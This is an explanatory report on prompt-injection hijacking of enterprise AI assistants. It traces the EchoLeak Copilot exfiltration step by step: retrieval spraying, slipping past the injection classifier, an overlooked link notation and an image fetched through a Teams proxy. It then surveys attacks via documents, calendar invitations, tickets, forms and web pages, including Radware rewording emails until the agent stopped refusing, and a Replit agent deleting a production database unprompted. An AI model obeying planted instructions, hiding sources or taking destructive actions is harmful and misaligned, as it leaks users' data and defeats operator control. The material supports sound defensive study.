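# AIjacking: how attackers take over enterprise AI assistants, and whether a gateway can stop them

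## What it means to hijack an enterprise AI assistant

An enterprise AI assistant is a language model connected to a company's own systems, such as its mail, files, calendars and customer records. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a well-known example. Employees or customers ask the assistant questions in ordinary language, and many assistants can also act, for instance by sending an email or changing a database entry. AIjacking, short for AI hijacking, means taking control of someone else's assistant so that it uses its access and tools for the attacker. The attacker usually does this by planting text in a message, document or web page that the assistant will read.

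One proposed defence is the AI gateway, a proxy that inspects traffic between assistants, models and tools at runtime. Whether a gateway can stop an attack depends on how the assistant turns text into actions.

### From text to action

A language model on its own only continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), predicts the next one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The text it can take in at one time is its context window. In an enterprise assistant, ordinary software fills this window with text from several sources. It starts with the system instructions, in which the company or its supplier sets out the assistant's job and limits, and then adds the user's request. Because the answer often depends on company material, the software also searches for relevant emails or files and pastes in what it finds. If the model has already used a tool,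 the software adds the result too.

The model then either answers or makes a tool call, a structured request to run a function. In Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024), Michael Bargury, co-founder and chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, explained that an assistant's developers supply a list of functions (search the company's data, search the web, send an email) rather than writing out every path the program may take. A component called the orchestrator prompts the model and runs the function specified in the model's response. The output of one function can become the input of the next. Bargury compares the result to a disposable application that the system composes for one request, runs and discards, with the user's prompt as the specification.

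These functions can read and change company data. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, as Bargury described it in August 2024, the built-in search covered the user's emails, Teams messages, calendar invitations, contacts and stored files. Plugins could add operations such as deleting files or changing sales records. Copilot uses delegated permissions here, meaning that it acts with the user's own access rights. Other assistants have their own accounts, with whatever rights the company gave them. In both cases, the database receives a permitted query from a legitimate account.

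Suppose a company selling kitchen appliances runs a support assistant. It reads every email sent to the support address, and it can query the customer database and send replies. A customer writes that a dishwasher has not arrived. The assistant's software places the email below the system instructions in the model's context window, and the model outputs a tool call to query the database with the order number. The software runs the query and adds the result to the context window. The model then drafts a reply with the delivery date and makes a second tool call to send it.

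Now a stranger writes to the same address. The email opens with an ordinary complaint, but further down, a passage written like an internal instruction tells the assistant to look up other customers and include their details in the reply. The software handles this email exactly as it handled the first. If the model treats the passage as part of its job, it outputs a query for the other customers' records. The query is well formed and the assistant's account is allowed to make it, so the database returns the records. They enter the window too, and the next tool call sends them to the stranger. The exfiltration (the movement of data to a place where the attacker can read it) used the function the company had built for answering its customers, and it required no stolen password or click from an employee.

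How much the stranger gets depends largely on what the company connected to the assistant. If the lookup function had returned only the orders belonging to the sender's address, the same email would have obtained almost nothing. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the worst case is whatever would follow from giving the attacker direct access to the tools. Security engineers have long called this pattern the "confused deputy", in which a component with privileges makes a request on behalf of someone who lacks them. Engineers can fix the classical version, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because the risk of confusion remains whatever the developer does.

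The model can fail to keep the company's text and the stranger's text apart even though developers label the parts of the window with role tags, which mark, for example, the user's words and the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examines why these labels fail. In the conversations used for training, tag and style always coincide, since text with a user tag also looks like something a user would write. To separate the two, the researchers took neutral passages of web text and wrapped each one in five different role tags in turn. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect the role. Because the wording was identical under every tag, the probes could only have learned to detect the tag.

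Using this instrument, the researchers found that style and tags affect the same internal features, and that style has the stronger effect when they conflict. When injected text imitates a trusted role, the model internally represents it as that role and gives it the same privileges. Other cues an attacker controls have the same effect, including the text's position and plain statements about who is speaking. On this account, the stranger's passage succeeds because it resembles an instruction and the label marking it as a customer's email has too little influence.

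### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

The stranger's technique is usually called prompt injection, which means giving a language model text that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) discusses examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 model to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore the task and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, even when Goodside's prompt warned it at length about such tricks. According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had already reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection".

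In direct prompt injection, the attacker addresses the model. Willison records an early case in which a recruitment startup's Twitter bot used GPT-3 to answer every mention of remote work, and strangers soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text in material that the assistant reads while working. David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it for interview. The indirect form matters more for enterprise assistants because an outsider rarely has a login but can nearly always send an email. The support example only just counts as indirect. The stranger wrote to the assistant's own address, but the assistant was processing the email as material for its work.

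Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a program pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database execute it. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier traces both attacks, and the older buffer overflow, to the mixing of data with commands.

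Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. Willison hoped in 2022 for a language model that would keep the two separate in the same way, but added a note to the post in April 2023 calling this extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. David C explains that a database engine processes commands and data differently, which gives engineers a boundary to enforce. A language model processes all of its input the same way, by predicting the next token. Training a model to prioritise instructions, or marking which passages are data, can make an attack harder, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish between the two. David C therefore warns that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection.

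### Jailbreaking and LLMjacking

Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to defeat the limits a model's maker built into it, for example by coaxing a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon. Willison (2024) objected to people calling this prompt injection. Under Willison's definitions, reproduced in the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt. A jailbreaker uses their own account and gains no access to anyone else's data, whereas the victim of a hijacking is the assistant's user or owner.

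The term "jailbreak" is used inconsistently, however. Pillar Security's *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks* notes that two standard references class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection: MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the 2025 list of risks from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. Security researchers also use "jailbreak" for one component of a hijacking. In *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, Bargury (2024) told the Black Hat security conference that an attacker needs a way in, a jailbreak and a way out. Here, the jailbreak is the wording that makes the assistant follow the attacker's instructions instead of its own. A product that promises protection against "jailbreaks" may therefore address either problem, or both.

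LLMjacking differs from AIjacking because the attacker steals the use of a model and doesn't need to redirect an assistant. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, reported for the security company Sysdig on attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to reach the language models that their victims rent. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* describes the motive as largely financial, since large models are expensive to run and the victim gets the bill.

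### Where the word comes from

The word "AIjacking" had an earlier, unrelated meaning. In October 2023, Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers AI Jacking Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* described an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. When an organisation there changes its name, the site redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If someone else registers the old name, the redirect stops working, and projects that still use that name download the new owner's files. Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* describes how the company's researchers took over one such name, whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. This attack targets the supply of models and doesn't involve an assistant or planted instructions.

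Bargury arrived at the current meaning in two steps. The first was "Remote Copilot Execution", presented at Black Hat in August 2024. The name plays on remote code execution, a type of flaw that lets an outsider run programs on someone else's machine and that security teams treat as an emergency. Bargury set three conditions for it: an outsider can get data into the application's context, the model interprets that data as instructions, and the assistant can do something of consequence. The appliance company's assistant meets all three, because outsiders can email it, its model follows instructions in those emails, and it can run queries and send replies.

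Bargury took the second step in April 2025 with *AIjacking Goes Beyond Prompt Injection*. "Copilot" had gone out of fashion by then, but Bargury's deeper objection was that both the earlier phrase and "prompt injection" imply a well-behaved system to which something bad happens. Bargury credits Willison's term with alerting security teams and prompting research into separating data from instructions, but says it also led people to expect that AI laboratories would eventually find an equivalent of the parameterised query. In Bargury's view, there is no well-behaved model to protect. A model trained on the internet will pursue its user's goals, an attacker's or its own "all the same", and an attacker can steer it through a prompt, its surroundings or traps in its training data. "AIjacking" therefore names the outcome to avoid without specifying the method.

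The complaint about SQL injection is well founded. David C makes it independently, and Willison had conceded the main point two years before Bargury wrote. The claim that the model is "tainted to its core" is harder to assess. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* offers some support. It describes a public competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and every model was hijacked at least once. But some models were hijacked much more often than others, so a company's choice of model matters, which Bargury's argument tends to obscure. Zenity also sells security for AI agents and has an interest in how customers picture the threat.

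Still, the choice of word affects how a company defends itself. A company that sees its problem as injected text will look for a filter to catch the text, while one that sees it as hijacking also has to ask what the assistant can do once the text gets through.

Not all later writers have kept Bargury's distinction. KDnuggets' *Facing The Threat of AIjacking*, by the data science educator Vinod Chugani, defines AIjacking as the manipulation of AI agents "through prompt injection", which makes the two terms nearly synonymous. The older term also remains in use. In August 2026, OWASP again put prompt injection at the top of its list of risks for language model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

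Official bodies use similar terms with narrower definitions. In January 2025, three months before Bargury's proposal, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined "agent hijacking" in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* as "a type of indirect prompt injection" that causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. In its account of the competition about a year later, NIST treats the two terms as equivalent. In its tests, however, NIST judges hijacking by outcome, counting an agent as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

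OWASP's counterpart is "Agent Goal Hijack", the first entry in its list of risks for AI agents, though the launch statement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) uses the name "Agent Behavior Hijacking". In the presentation *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, describes it as an agent "steered toward someone else's objectives" and uses a variant of the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot as the example. OWASP lists tool misuse and privilege abuse as separate risks, although a single email to the appliance company's assistant could involve all three. It also has a separate entry for "rogue agents", which Sotiropoulos illustrates with a coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a production database during a maintenance task it had invented. The deletion was not a hijacking, because no outsider directed the agent.

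In this report, AIjacking means an outsider's control over an assistant's access and tools, as Bargury uses the term. Prompt injection is the usual way to gain that control. An email with hidden instructions counts as AIjacking only if the assistant acts on them, and is otherwise just an attempted injection.

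## EchoLeak: one attack followed step by step

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider obtain a company's internal data by sending one email to an employee. Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found it in January 2025 and published it on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed it. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account. The attack got past Copilot's filter for planted instructions and two further barriers meant to stop data from leaving.

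### The attacker's position

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, sets out the threat model, the assumptions about what each side can do. The attacker can send an email but has no inside access, including an account at the company or any way to query Copilot. The email is plain text without malware, so ordinary mail security delivers it. The employee uses Copilot normally, for instance to summarise recent messages or find information about a project, and Copilot has the same access rights as the employee.

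The appliance company's support assistant could send replies, and it sent out the customer records in one of them. Copilot could not send email on its own, and Microsoft lists human approval for sending content out as one of its safeguards, so the EchoLeak attacker needed another way to get data out.

Aim called EchoLeak the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim did not have to make a mistake. The victim did have to use Copilot. Goldman (2025) wrote in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Copilot "scans the user's emails in the background", which suggests that the email's arrival was enough. In Ravia's more detailed account, the email has no effect until the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the email as relevant material.

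### From the inbox to the model

Copilot finds company material for its answers through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Many RAG systems convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects have similar embeddings. The software then picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A short email on one subject comes up only for questions about that subject. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) calls an injection "a dud" if the software never retrieves it.

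The researchers wrote a long email covering many routine office subjects. They expected the software to split it into chunks, each close to a different set of likely questions. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying". The team did not know how Copilot's retrieval engine worked, but in their demonstration Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. No defence blocked this step, because combining outside email with internal documents is part of Copilot's purpose.

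Copilot used a classifier to keep indirect prompt injections, which Microsoft calls "cross-prompt injection attacks" (XPIA), from reaching the model. Microsoft (2025) describes a classifier of this kind, Prompt Shields, which it trains on known injection techniques in several languages. Aim's email got past Copilot's classifier because it read like a request to the employee and did not appear to address an AI system. Companies receive emails like that all day, and a filter that blocked them all would make the assistant useless for email. Ravia considers such an email inherently difficult to detect, though not impossible, and adds that good training data on real injections is scarce. The classifier may not be able to recognize an attack from its wording alone, because a sentence that is harmless when a person reads it can be dangerous when an assistant does.

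The model then followed the planted instruction, selecting sensitive information from its context window and writing it into a web address in its answer. According to Ravia, the attack could expose anything in that window, including the chat history, the files and messages Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's name. A single answer therefore put at risk only what Copilot had gathered for that conversation, not everything the employee could open.

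Copilot's permission checks worked throughout but did not stop the attack, because the employee was entitled to see all of this material. McHugh classes the attack as mainly "capability abuse", the confused-deputy pattern, rather than an attack that overcomes a model's refusal training. Ravia proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for an untrusted message that makes a model draw on trusted data elsewhere in its context. Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as an extension of an attack already seen in a dozen products, not as a new pattern.

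### From the answer to the attacker

EchoLeak got data out by exploiting how browsers load images. A web address can contain data, and servers normally log the addresses that visitors request. If an image's address contains a password, requesting the image sends the password to whoever runs the server. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting, links and images, which the chat window turns into a web page. The browser automatically fetches any image on that page.

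This technique was about two years old. Willison (2023) described Roman Samoilenko's use of it against ChatGPT in April 2023 and later added that mitigation had begun that December. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes the same way of getting data out of Microsoft's Bing Chat, where the malicious text could be in a comment or advertisement on a web page. Microsoft 365 Copilot had two defences against this technique.

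The first was link redaction, in which software removed outside links and images from Copilot's answer before they could reach the employee's screen. But Markdown has more than one way of writing a link, and the software recognised only the most common. Aim's researchers first used this gap to get a link through, which the employee would have had to click. They then did the same with an image, which required no click.

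The second defence was the browser's content security policy, a list of the domains from which a page may load material. Copilot's list consisted mostly of Microsoft domains, so the browser refused to fetch an image from the attacker's server. However, some Microsoft services on the list would fetch an outside address on request. The researchers found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for company websites, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A preview service in Teams had no such condition. The browser asked Teams for the image, which the policy allowed, and a Microsoft server then requested the attacker's address, which contained the data. The policy did not block this second request because it controlled only requests from the browser.

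Copilot normally cites its sources, and a citation might have led the employee to the strange email. The email also contained an instruction not to cite it, and the model followed it. Reddy and Gujral write that the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. This distinction helps explain why the barriers failed in different ways. The classifier was probabilistic. Link redaction and the content security policy were deterministic, but their guarantees covered only the cases their rules described. Engineers can close such a gap once they know about it, by adding the missing notation or restricting the Teams service. They can also retrain the classifier on the email that got through, but this does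 not guarantee that it will catch an attack worded differently.

Even so, finding every gap is difficult. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, used Bing's image search the way EchoLeak had used Teams, although the victim had to click a link first. Microsoft has patched that flaw too.

### Severity and repair

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). According to the full record, published by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), both judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network with little difficulty, no account and no action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality was high. The scores differ because only Microsoft judged that the flaw also had a small effect on the integrity of data and that its damage crossed from one security domain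 into another, which the scoring system calls a change of scope.

The repair took about five months. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that this was very long for such a flaw, partly because the right teams at Microsoft had to learn about a new type of problem. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further issues in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May and mention changes that strip the overlooked link notation and embedded images from content arriving from outside. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft made the repair there and customers had nothing to install. This hosting also means that the attack would not necessarily have passed through a customer's own gateway.

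To Ravia's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. A company could have reduced the possible loss by using Microsoft's sensitivity labels and policies to keep Copilot from summarising certain files, but the route for sending data out would have remained open.

Microsoft told Fortune that no customers were affected, and Aim knew of none. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Three days after publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed exploitation as "none". These statements rest largely on Microsoft's knowledge of its own service. Microsoft was better placed to check than its customers, because the stolen data would have passed through a Teams server and employees would have seen almost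 no sign of the attack.

### The mitigations in the case study

Reddy and Gujral propose measures for each stage of the attack and say which stages they expect each measure to block. The table gives their expectations for the last stage, the zero-click leak.

| Measure | What it does | Expected to stop the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt partitioning | Tags outside text and tells the model not to obey it | No |
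| Provenance gating | Uses only internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones | No |
| Output policy gate | Restricts answers to a safe format | No |
| Egress monitoring | Scans outgoing content for personal data and web addresses | No |
| Address allowlist | Blocks links to domains the company has not approved | Yes |
| Strict content security policy | Limits the domains the browser may contact | Yes |
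| Signed media proxy | Loads images through a proxy that requires a valid signature | Yes |
| Human approval | Asks the user before the assistant uses outside content | Yes |

The measures that only change what the model reads or how it may answer all have a "no" in the table, and most of those with a "yes" control where the browser can send a request. This fits how the attack worked, but the table is based on reasoning rather than tests. One passage in the case study refers to "our tests", but its limitations section states that the authors ran no experiments. The table's entry for provenance gating also conflicts with the case study's text, which argues that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing, since an email that stays out of the context window cannot influence the answer. With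 this measure, however, the assistant would ignore some relevant mail.

Some of the favourable entries hold only under certain conditions. EchoLeak's last request went to an approved domain, so an allowlist or content security policy would have stopped it only if no approved service fetched outside addresses on demand. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping the list short, avoiding wildcards and sending permitted requests through an internal proxy, which would reduce this risk. Human approval works only if employees read what they approve, and Microsoft acknowledges that requiring approval makes a product less convenient.

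Another reason to doubt prompt partitioning is that it relies on the kind of label that *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found to be weak. Reddy and Gujral recommend several layers of defense and continual adversarial testing, and do not claim that any single measure is enough.

### What one demonstration can establish

EchoLeak proved that an outsider with only an email address could have extracted internal data from a widely used commercial assistant, even though its maker had installed an injection filter. One working attack is enough to prove this and to refute any claim that such a filter makes an assistant safe to connect to both outside email and confidential files.

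The demonstration is much weaker evidence about risk. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, classes EchoLeak as an observation on a real system but says it did not establish "known exploitation against customers". Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but "real-world" can refer only to the product, because the only people known to have carried out the attack are the researchers who built it. Gruss told Goldman that the team spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. Ordinary criminals might not spend that long, although anyone copying a published method would need far less time.

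Ravia's account also gives no success rate, and it doesn't report how many emails the team tried, what share of ordinary questions caused Copilot to retrieve the email, or how often the model followed the email's instructions after retrieving it. Aim also had a product to sell, and the account ends by recommending the company's real-time guardrails against scope violations without giving any test results for them.

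The same gap limits what we can learn from EchoLeak about filters. Ravia writes that the team bypassed the classifier "easily", which suggests that this step took little effort, but we can't tell from one successful email how many others the classifier would have caught. The email could have got past a classifier that stops 99 of every 100 planted emails or one that stops almost none.

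## The inputs that carry an attack: demonstrations on commercial assistants

EchoLeak arrived by email and took effect when an employee asked Copilot a question. Researchers have also hijacked commercial assistants through shared documents, calendar invitations, support tickets, web pages and the notes an assistant keeps about its user. These inputs differ mainly in who can write to them and what makes the assistant read them. For example, anyone can email a public mailbox, but some assistants read a message only when it is relevant to an employee's question.

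Several of the demonstrations belong to AgentFlayer, a group of attacks that Bargury's company, Zenity, presented at Black Hat in August 2025. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* lists the targets as ChatGPT, Copilot Studio, Cursor, Gemini and Salesforce Einstein.

### Email to an assistant that acts automatically

Microsoft promoted Copilot Studio, its product for building agents without writing code, with a video about a customer service agent much like the appliance company's support assistant. The agent, made by the consultancy McKinsey & Co., read incoming emails, looked up missing details in customer databases and forwarded each request to the right representative. For Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* report on Copilot Studio, researchers built a simplified replica of the agent, connected it to the customer database Salesforce and attacked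 it by email.

The attacker needed only the mailbox address. In the first email, they got the agent to send back the names of its tools and reference files. In the next, they asked for the contents of one of those files, which listed the representative for each customer account, and the agent sent the whole list. It had only about ten rows, but Zenity says one reply could hold about a hundred. In another email, the attacker told the agent to run its Salesforce lookup and return the results. The agent replied with dozens of full customer records, as many as fit in one message.

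An incoming email triggered the agent, so the attack required no action from anyone at the company. The agent sent the data out in an ordinary reply, so the link redaction and browser policy that EchoLeak had to get around would not have stopped it.

Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid Zenity $8,000. Microsoft did not say how the fix worked, but Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly a classifier that now caught the malicious emails. Zenity compares this to adding one sample of malware to a blocklist, because an attacker can reword the same request, change its tone or translate it.

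The comparison is plausible, and EchoLeak had got past a Microsoft classifier a few months earlier. But Zenity argues that injection "is still possible" without showing a reworded email that beat the new filter. The security company Tenable later gave the claim some support by using a simple injection to make an agent on the same product, Copilot Studio, disclose several customers' records. Tenable had built the agent, a travel-booking assistant, with dummy data. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* adds that the injection exposed card details and cut the price of a trip to $0.

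Zenity also blames the agent's setup, and advises companies to list the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. That would work for an internal mailbox, but a customer service mailbox has to accept mail from strangers, so the company would have to restrict what the agent can look up and who it can send the results to.

It is unclear how many companies are exposed in this way. Zenity counted over 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that engage with the internet, according to SecurityWeek, or over 3,500, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. Neither figure shows how many of those agents can reach customer data.

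### Shared documents and calendar invitations

OpenAI's connectors let ChatGPT search a user's accounts with other services, such as Google Drive and GitHub. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* post on ChatGPT, the attacker hides instructions in a document in tiny white text, and the victim uploads it and asks for a summary. ChatGPT then searches the victim's Google Drive for API keys, which are passwords that programs use to reach other services, and writes the keys into the address of an image. The browser sends out the keys when it loads the image, as in EchoLeak.

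OpenAI had anticipated this, so ChatGPT sent each image's address to a service that judged whether the address was safe before displaying the image. This check blocked the researchers' first attempt but accepted the image once they moved it to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage. Azure customers can log every request for a stored file, including any data attached to the address, so the keys appeared in the researchers' log. EchoLeak had used a trusted Teams service in much the same way.

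Accounts differ on what the victim had to do. In Zenity's demonstration, the victim uploads the document. The Decoder reported that the attacker only had to share the document with the victim, whose harmless request to summarise a recent meeting could then trigger the attack. The difference matters for staff training, because a careful employee might decline to upload a stranger's file but would have no reason to avoid asking about a meeting. OpenAI quickly patched the specific flaw.

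In December 2025, Noma Security published GeminiJack, an attack on Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of AI assistant tools for companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describes the steps. The attacker sends a shared document, calendar invitation or email containing instructions to search for sensitive terms. When an employee later runs a routine search, Gemini retrieves the attacker's text along with the genuine results. It follows the instructions, searches the company's data for those terms and puts what it finds into an image address.

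The company decides in advance which sources Gemini Enterprise may search, and the system then has access to them for every query. Instructions in one planted document could therefore make it search mail, calendars and files together, whatever the employee had asked about.

Noma reported the flaw in June 2025, and the two companies had resolved it by November. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval and indexing systems, and separated it from Vertex AI Search, a related product with the same weakness. According to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, Noma wrote in its blog post that the fix addressed the "core issue of instruction/content confusion". But Sasi Levi, Noma's security research lead, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details. If David C is right that language models have no internal boundary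 between instructions and data, a change to the retrieval system can reduce that confusion but is unlikely to end it.

A calendar invitation is a convenient way to deliver an attack because the attacker needs only an email address to send one. In September 2025, the researcher Eito Miyamura used an invitation to make ChatGPT search a victim's Gmail and leak what it found, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails*. The victim only had to ask ChatGPT for something that made it read the calendar. The security company SafeBreach put instructions for Gemini in the title of a calendar event, and Gemini's filters did not block them in the tests, according to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*.

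A hijacked assistant can also do harm without sending data out. In Zenity's AgentFlayer demonstration on Gemini, the victim asked for a customer's bank account and Gemini gave the attacker's account instead. A company that paid the next invoice to that account would lose money, and a control that monitors outgoing data would not detect the attack. Google told SecurityWeek that it had since deployed layered defences that fix this type of issue.

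### Tickets, forms and customer records

Company software often copies a stranger's words into an internal system, where they look like the company's own data. Software teams track tasks as tickets in Jira, for example, and outsiders normally have no account there. But Willison (2025), in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, points out that many companies connect Jira to Zendesk, a customer support service, so that an email to support automatically becomes a Jira ticket. Zenity found hundreds of systems that automatically open tickets from email.

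Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, can be connected to Jira through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for linking assistants to tools. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* post on Jira, Cursor reads a malicious ticket while working for a developer, searches the code repository or the developer's computer for secrets, and sends them to the attacker. The ticket presents the search as part of fixing a bug. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) attributes the danger to combining untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and an agent that can act. Each connection made sense for the developer, but the company may never have considered them together.

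According to Zenity, the vendors had patched only the ChatGPT and Copilot Studio flaws by August 2025 and had marked the rest, including Cursor's, as "won't fix". This was out of date for at least Salesforce, which told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the flaw in its Einstein assistant on 11 July, almost a month before Zenity's presentation. Zenity had shown that a malicious customer case could make Einstein change the email addresses on all cases, which would route a company's correspondence with its customers through the attacker's server.

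Attackers can use web forms in a similar way. CSO Online (2026) reported in April that Capsule Security had found flaws in Copilot Studio and in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. An outsider could type instructions into a form, and the agent that processed it would send customer records to the attacker's server. Microsoft had patched its flaw in January, but Claw Times reported that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving. Salesforce fixed the specific scenario and made human confirmation the default for actions that agents take by email.

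The most extensive test of this kind involved error reports. Sentry collects errors from running software, and developers let coding agents read its reports to find the cause of a fault. Hackread's *Agentjacking* recounts how the security company Tenet used fake error reports to steer such agents in June 2026. Agents at more than 100 organisations, including a technology company valued at about $250 billion, ran Tenet's harmless test code. These were working installations, so the result is better evidence of exposure than an attack on a replica. Sentry responded with a filter for the specific text Tenet had used, so other wordings have to be caught separately.

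### Email read by a research agent in the provider's cloud

ShadowLeak targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. A user can connect it to Gmail and let it browse the web at the same time. Radware discovered the attack, and its report *ShadowLeak* describes an email that looks like a message about a company restructuring. The email tells the agent to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and to open a web page whose URL includes them. The agent does this only when the user asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails and it reads the attacker's message with the others.

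Researchers at the security company Radware failed several times before their attack worked. When the email asked for personal data to be sent to an outside address, the agent recognised the request as malicious. It also refused when the email claimed that the user had asked for this. The researchers made progress by questioning the agent about its tools and reading the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. In later attempts the agent sometimes opened the page but left out the data. The email that worked described the task as authorised personnel work and had the agent encode the data before sending it, so that the component making the request did not receive readable personal details. Radware reports success in 100% of repeated tests but does not say how many it ran.

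ShadowLeak sent the data from OpenAI's own servers, where Deep Research opened the page, rather than through the victim's browser as EchoLeak and the ChatGPT attack on Google Drive had. A company's web gateway, browser policies and laptop security software were not involved in that request, so they could not have stopped it. The traffic would also have bypassed a company's own AI gateway, because the agent read and sent the data elsewhere. Radware also found no equivalent of ChatGPT's image check on the addresses the agent could open.

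Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware published another attack on ChatGPT, ZombieAgent, in January 2026. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, it also starts with an email with hidden text that ChatGPT reads at the user's request.

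### Web pages read by browser agents

An agentic browser contains an assistant that can click, type and move between websites on the user's behalf. It works inside the user's logged-in sessions, so it can reach any account the user has open.

In March 2026 Zenity (2026) announced PleaseFix, a family of flaws in such browsers, including Perplexity's Comet. The main demonstrations on Comet used a calendar invitation, though this was just one possible carrier, according to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*. When the user asked Comet to deal with the appointment, it followed the instructions in the invitation, opened files on the user's computer and leaked their contents. A second attack took over the user's account with the password manager 1Password. It worked only if the 1Password extension was installed and unlocked and the account lacked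 two-factor authentication (*A Calendar Invite Was All It Took*, 2026).

Zenity Labs reported the file attack on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity rated it critical. Researchers bypassed the first patch within days in January 2026. Perplexity then changed the browser's code to block the type of address used to open local files, and Zenity confirmed on 13 February that this fix worked. Unlike Microsoft's repair of Copilot Studio, it doesn't depend on recognising a malicious message, because the agent cannot open local files through those addresses whatever the invitation contains. But the block does not protect the user's online accounts. Perplexity and 1Password also shipped other protections, but users had to switch some of them on, so The Decoder described the default configuration as still exposed.

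At Black Hat in August 2026, Zenity demonstrated an attack that used an ordinary web page. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that the researchers asked Atlas, OpenAI's browser, to sign up for a newsletter through a link posted on X. The page contained hidden instructions to open the user's WhatsApp session and message every contact, and Atlas followed them. The message invited each contact to sign up for the same newsletter, so the attack could have spread to anyone who passed the request to a similar agent.

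Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one website from interfering with another. The newsletter page therefore could not have accessed WhatsApp itself, but the agent could because it was allowed to visit both sites as the user.

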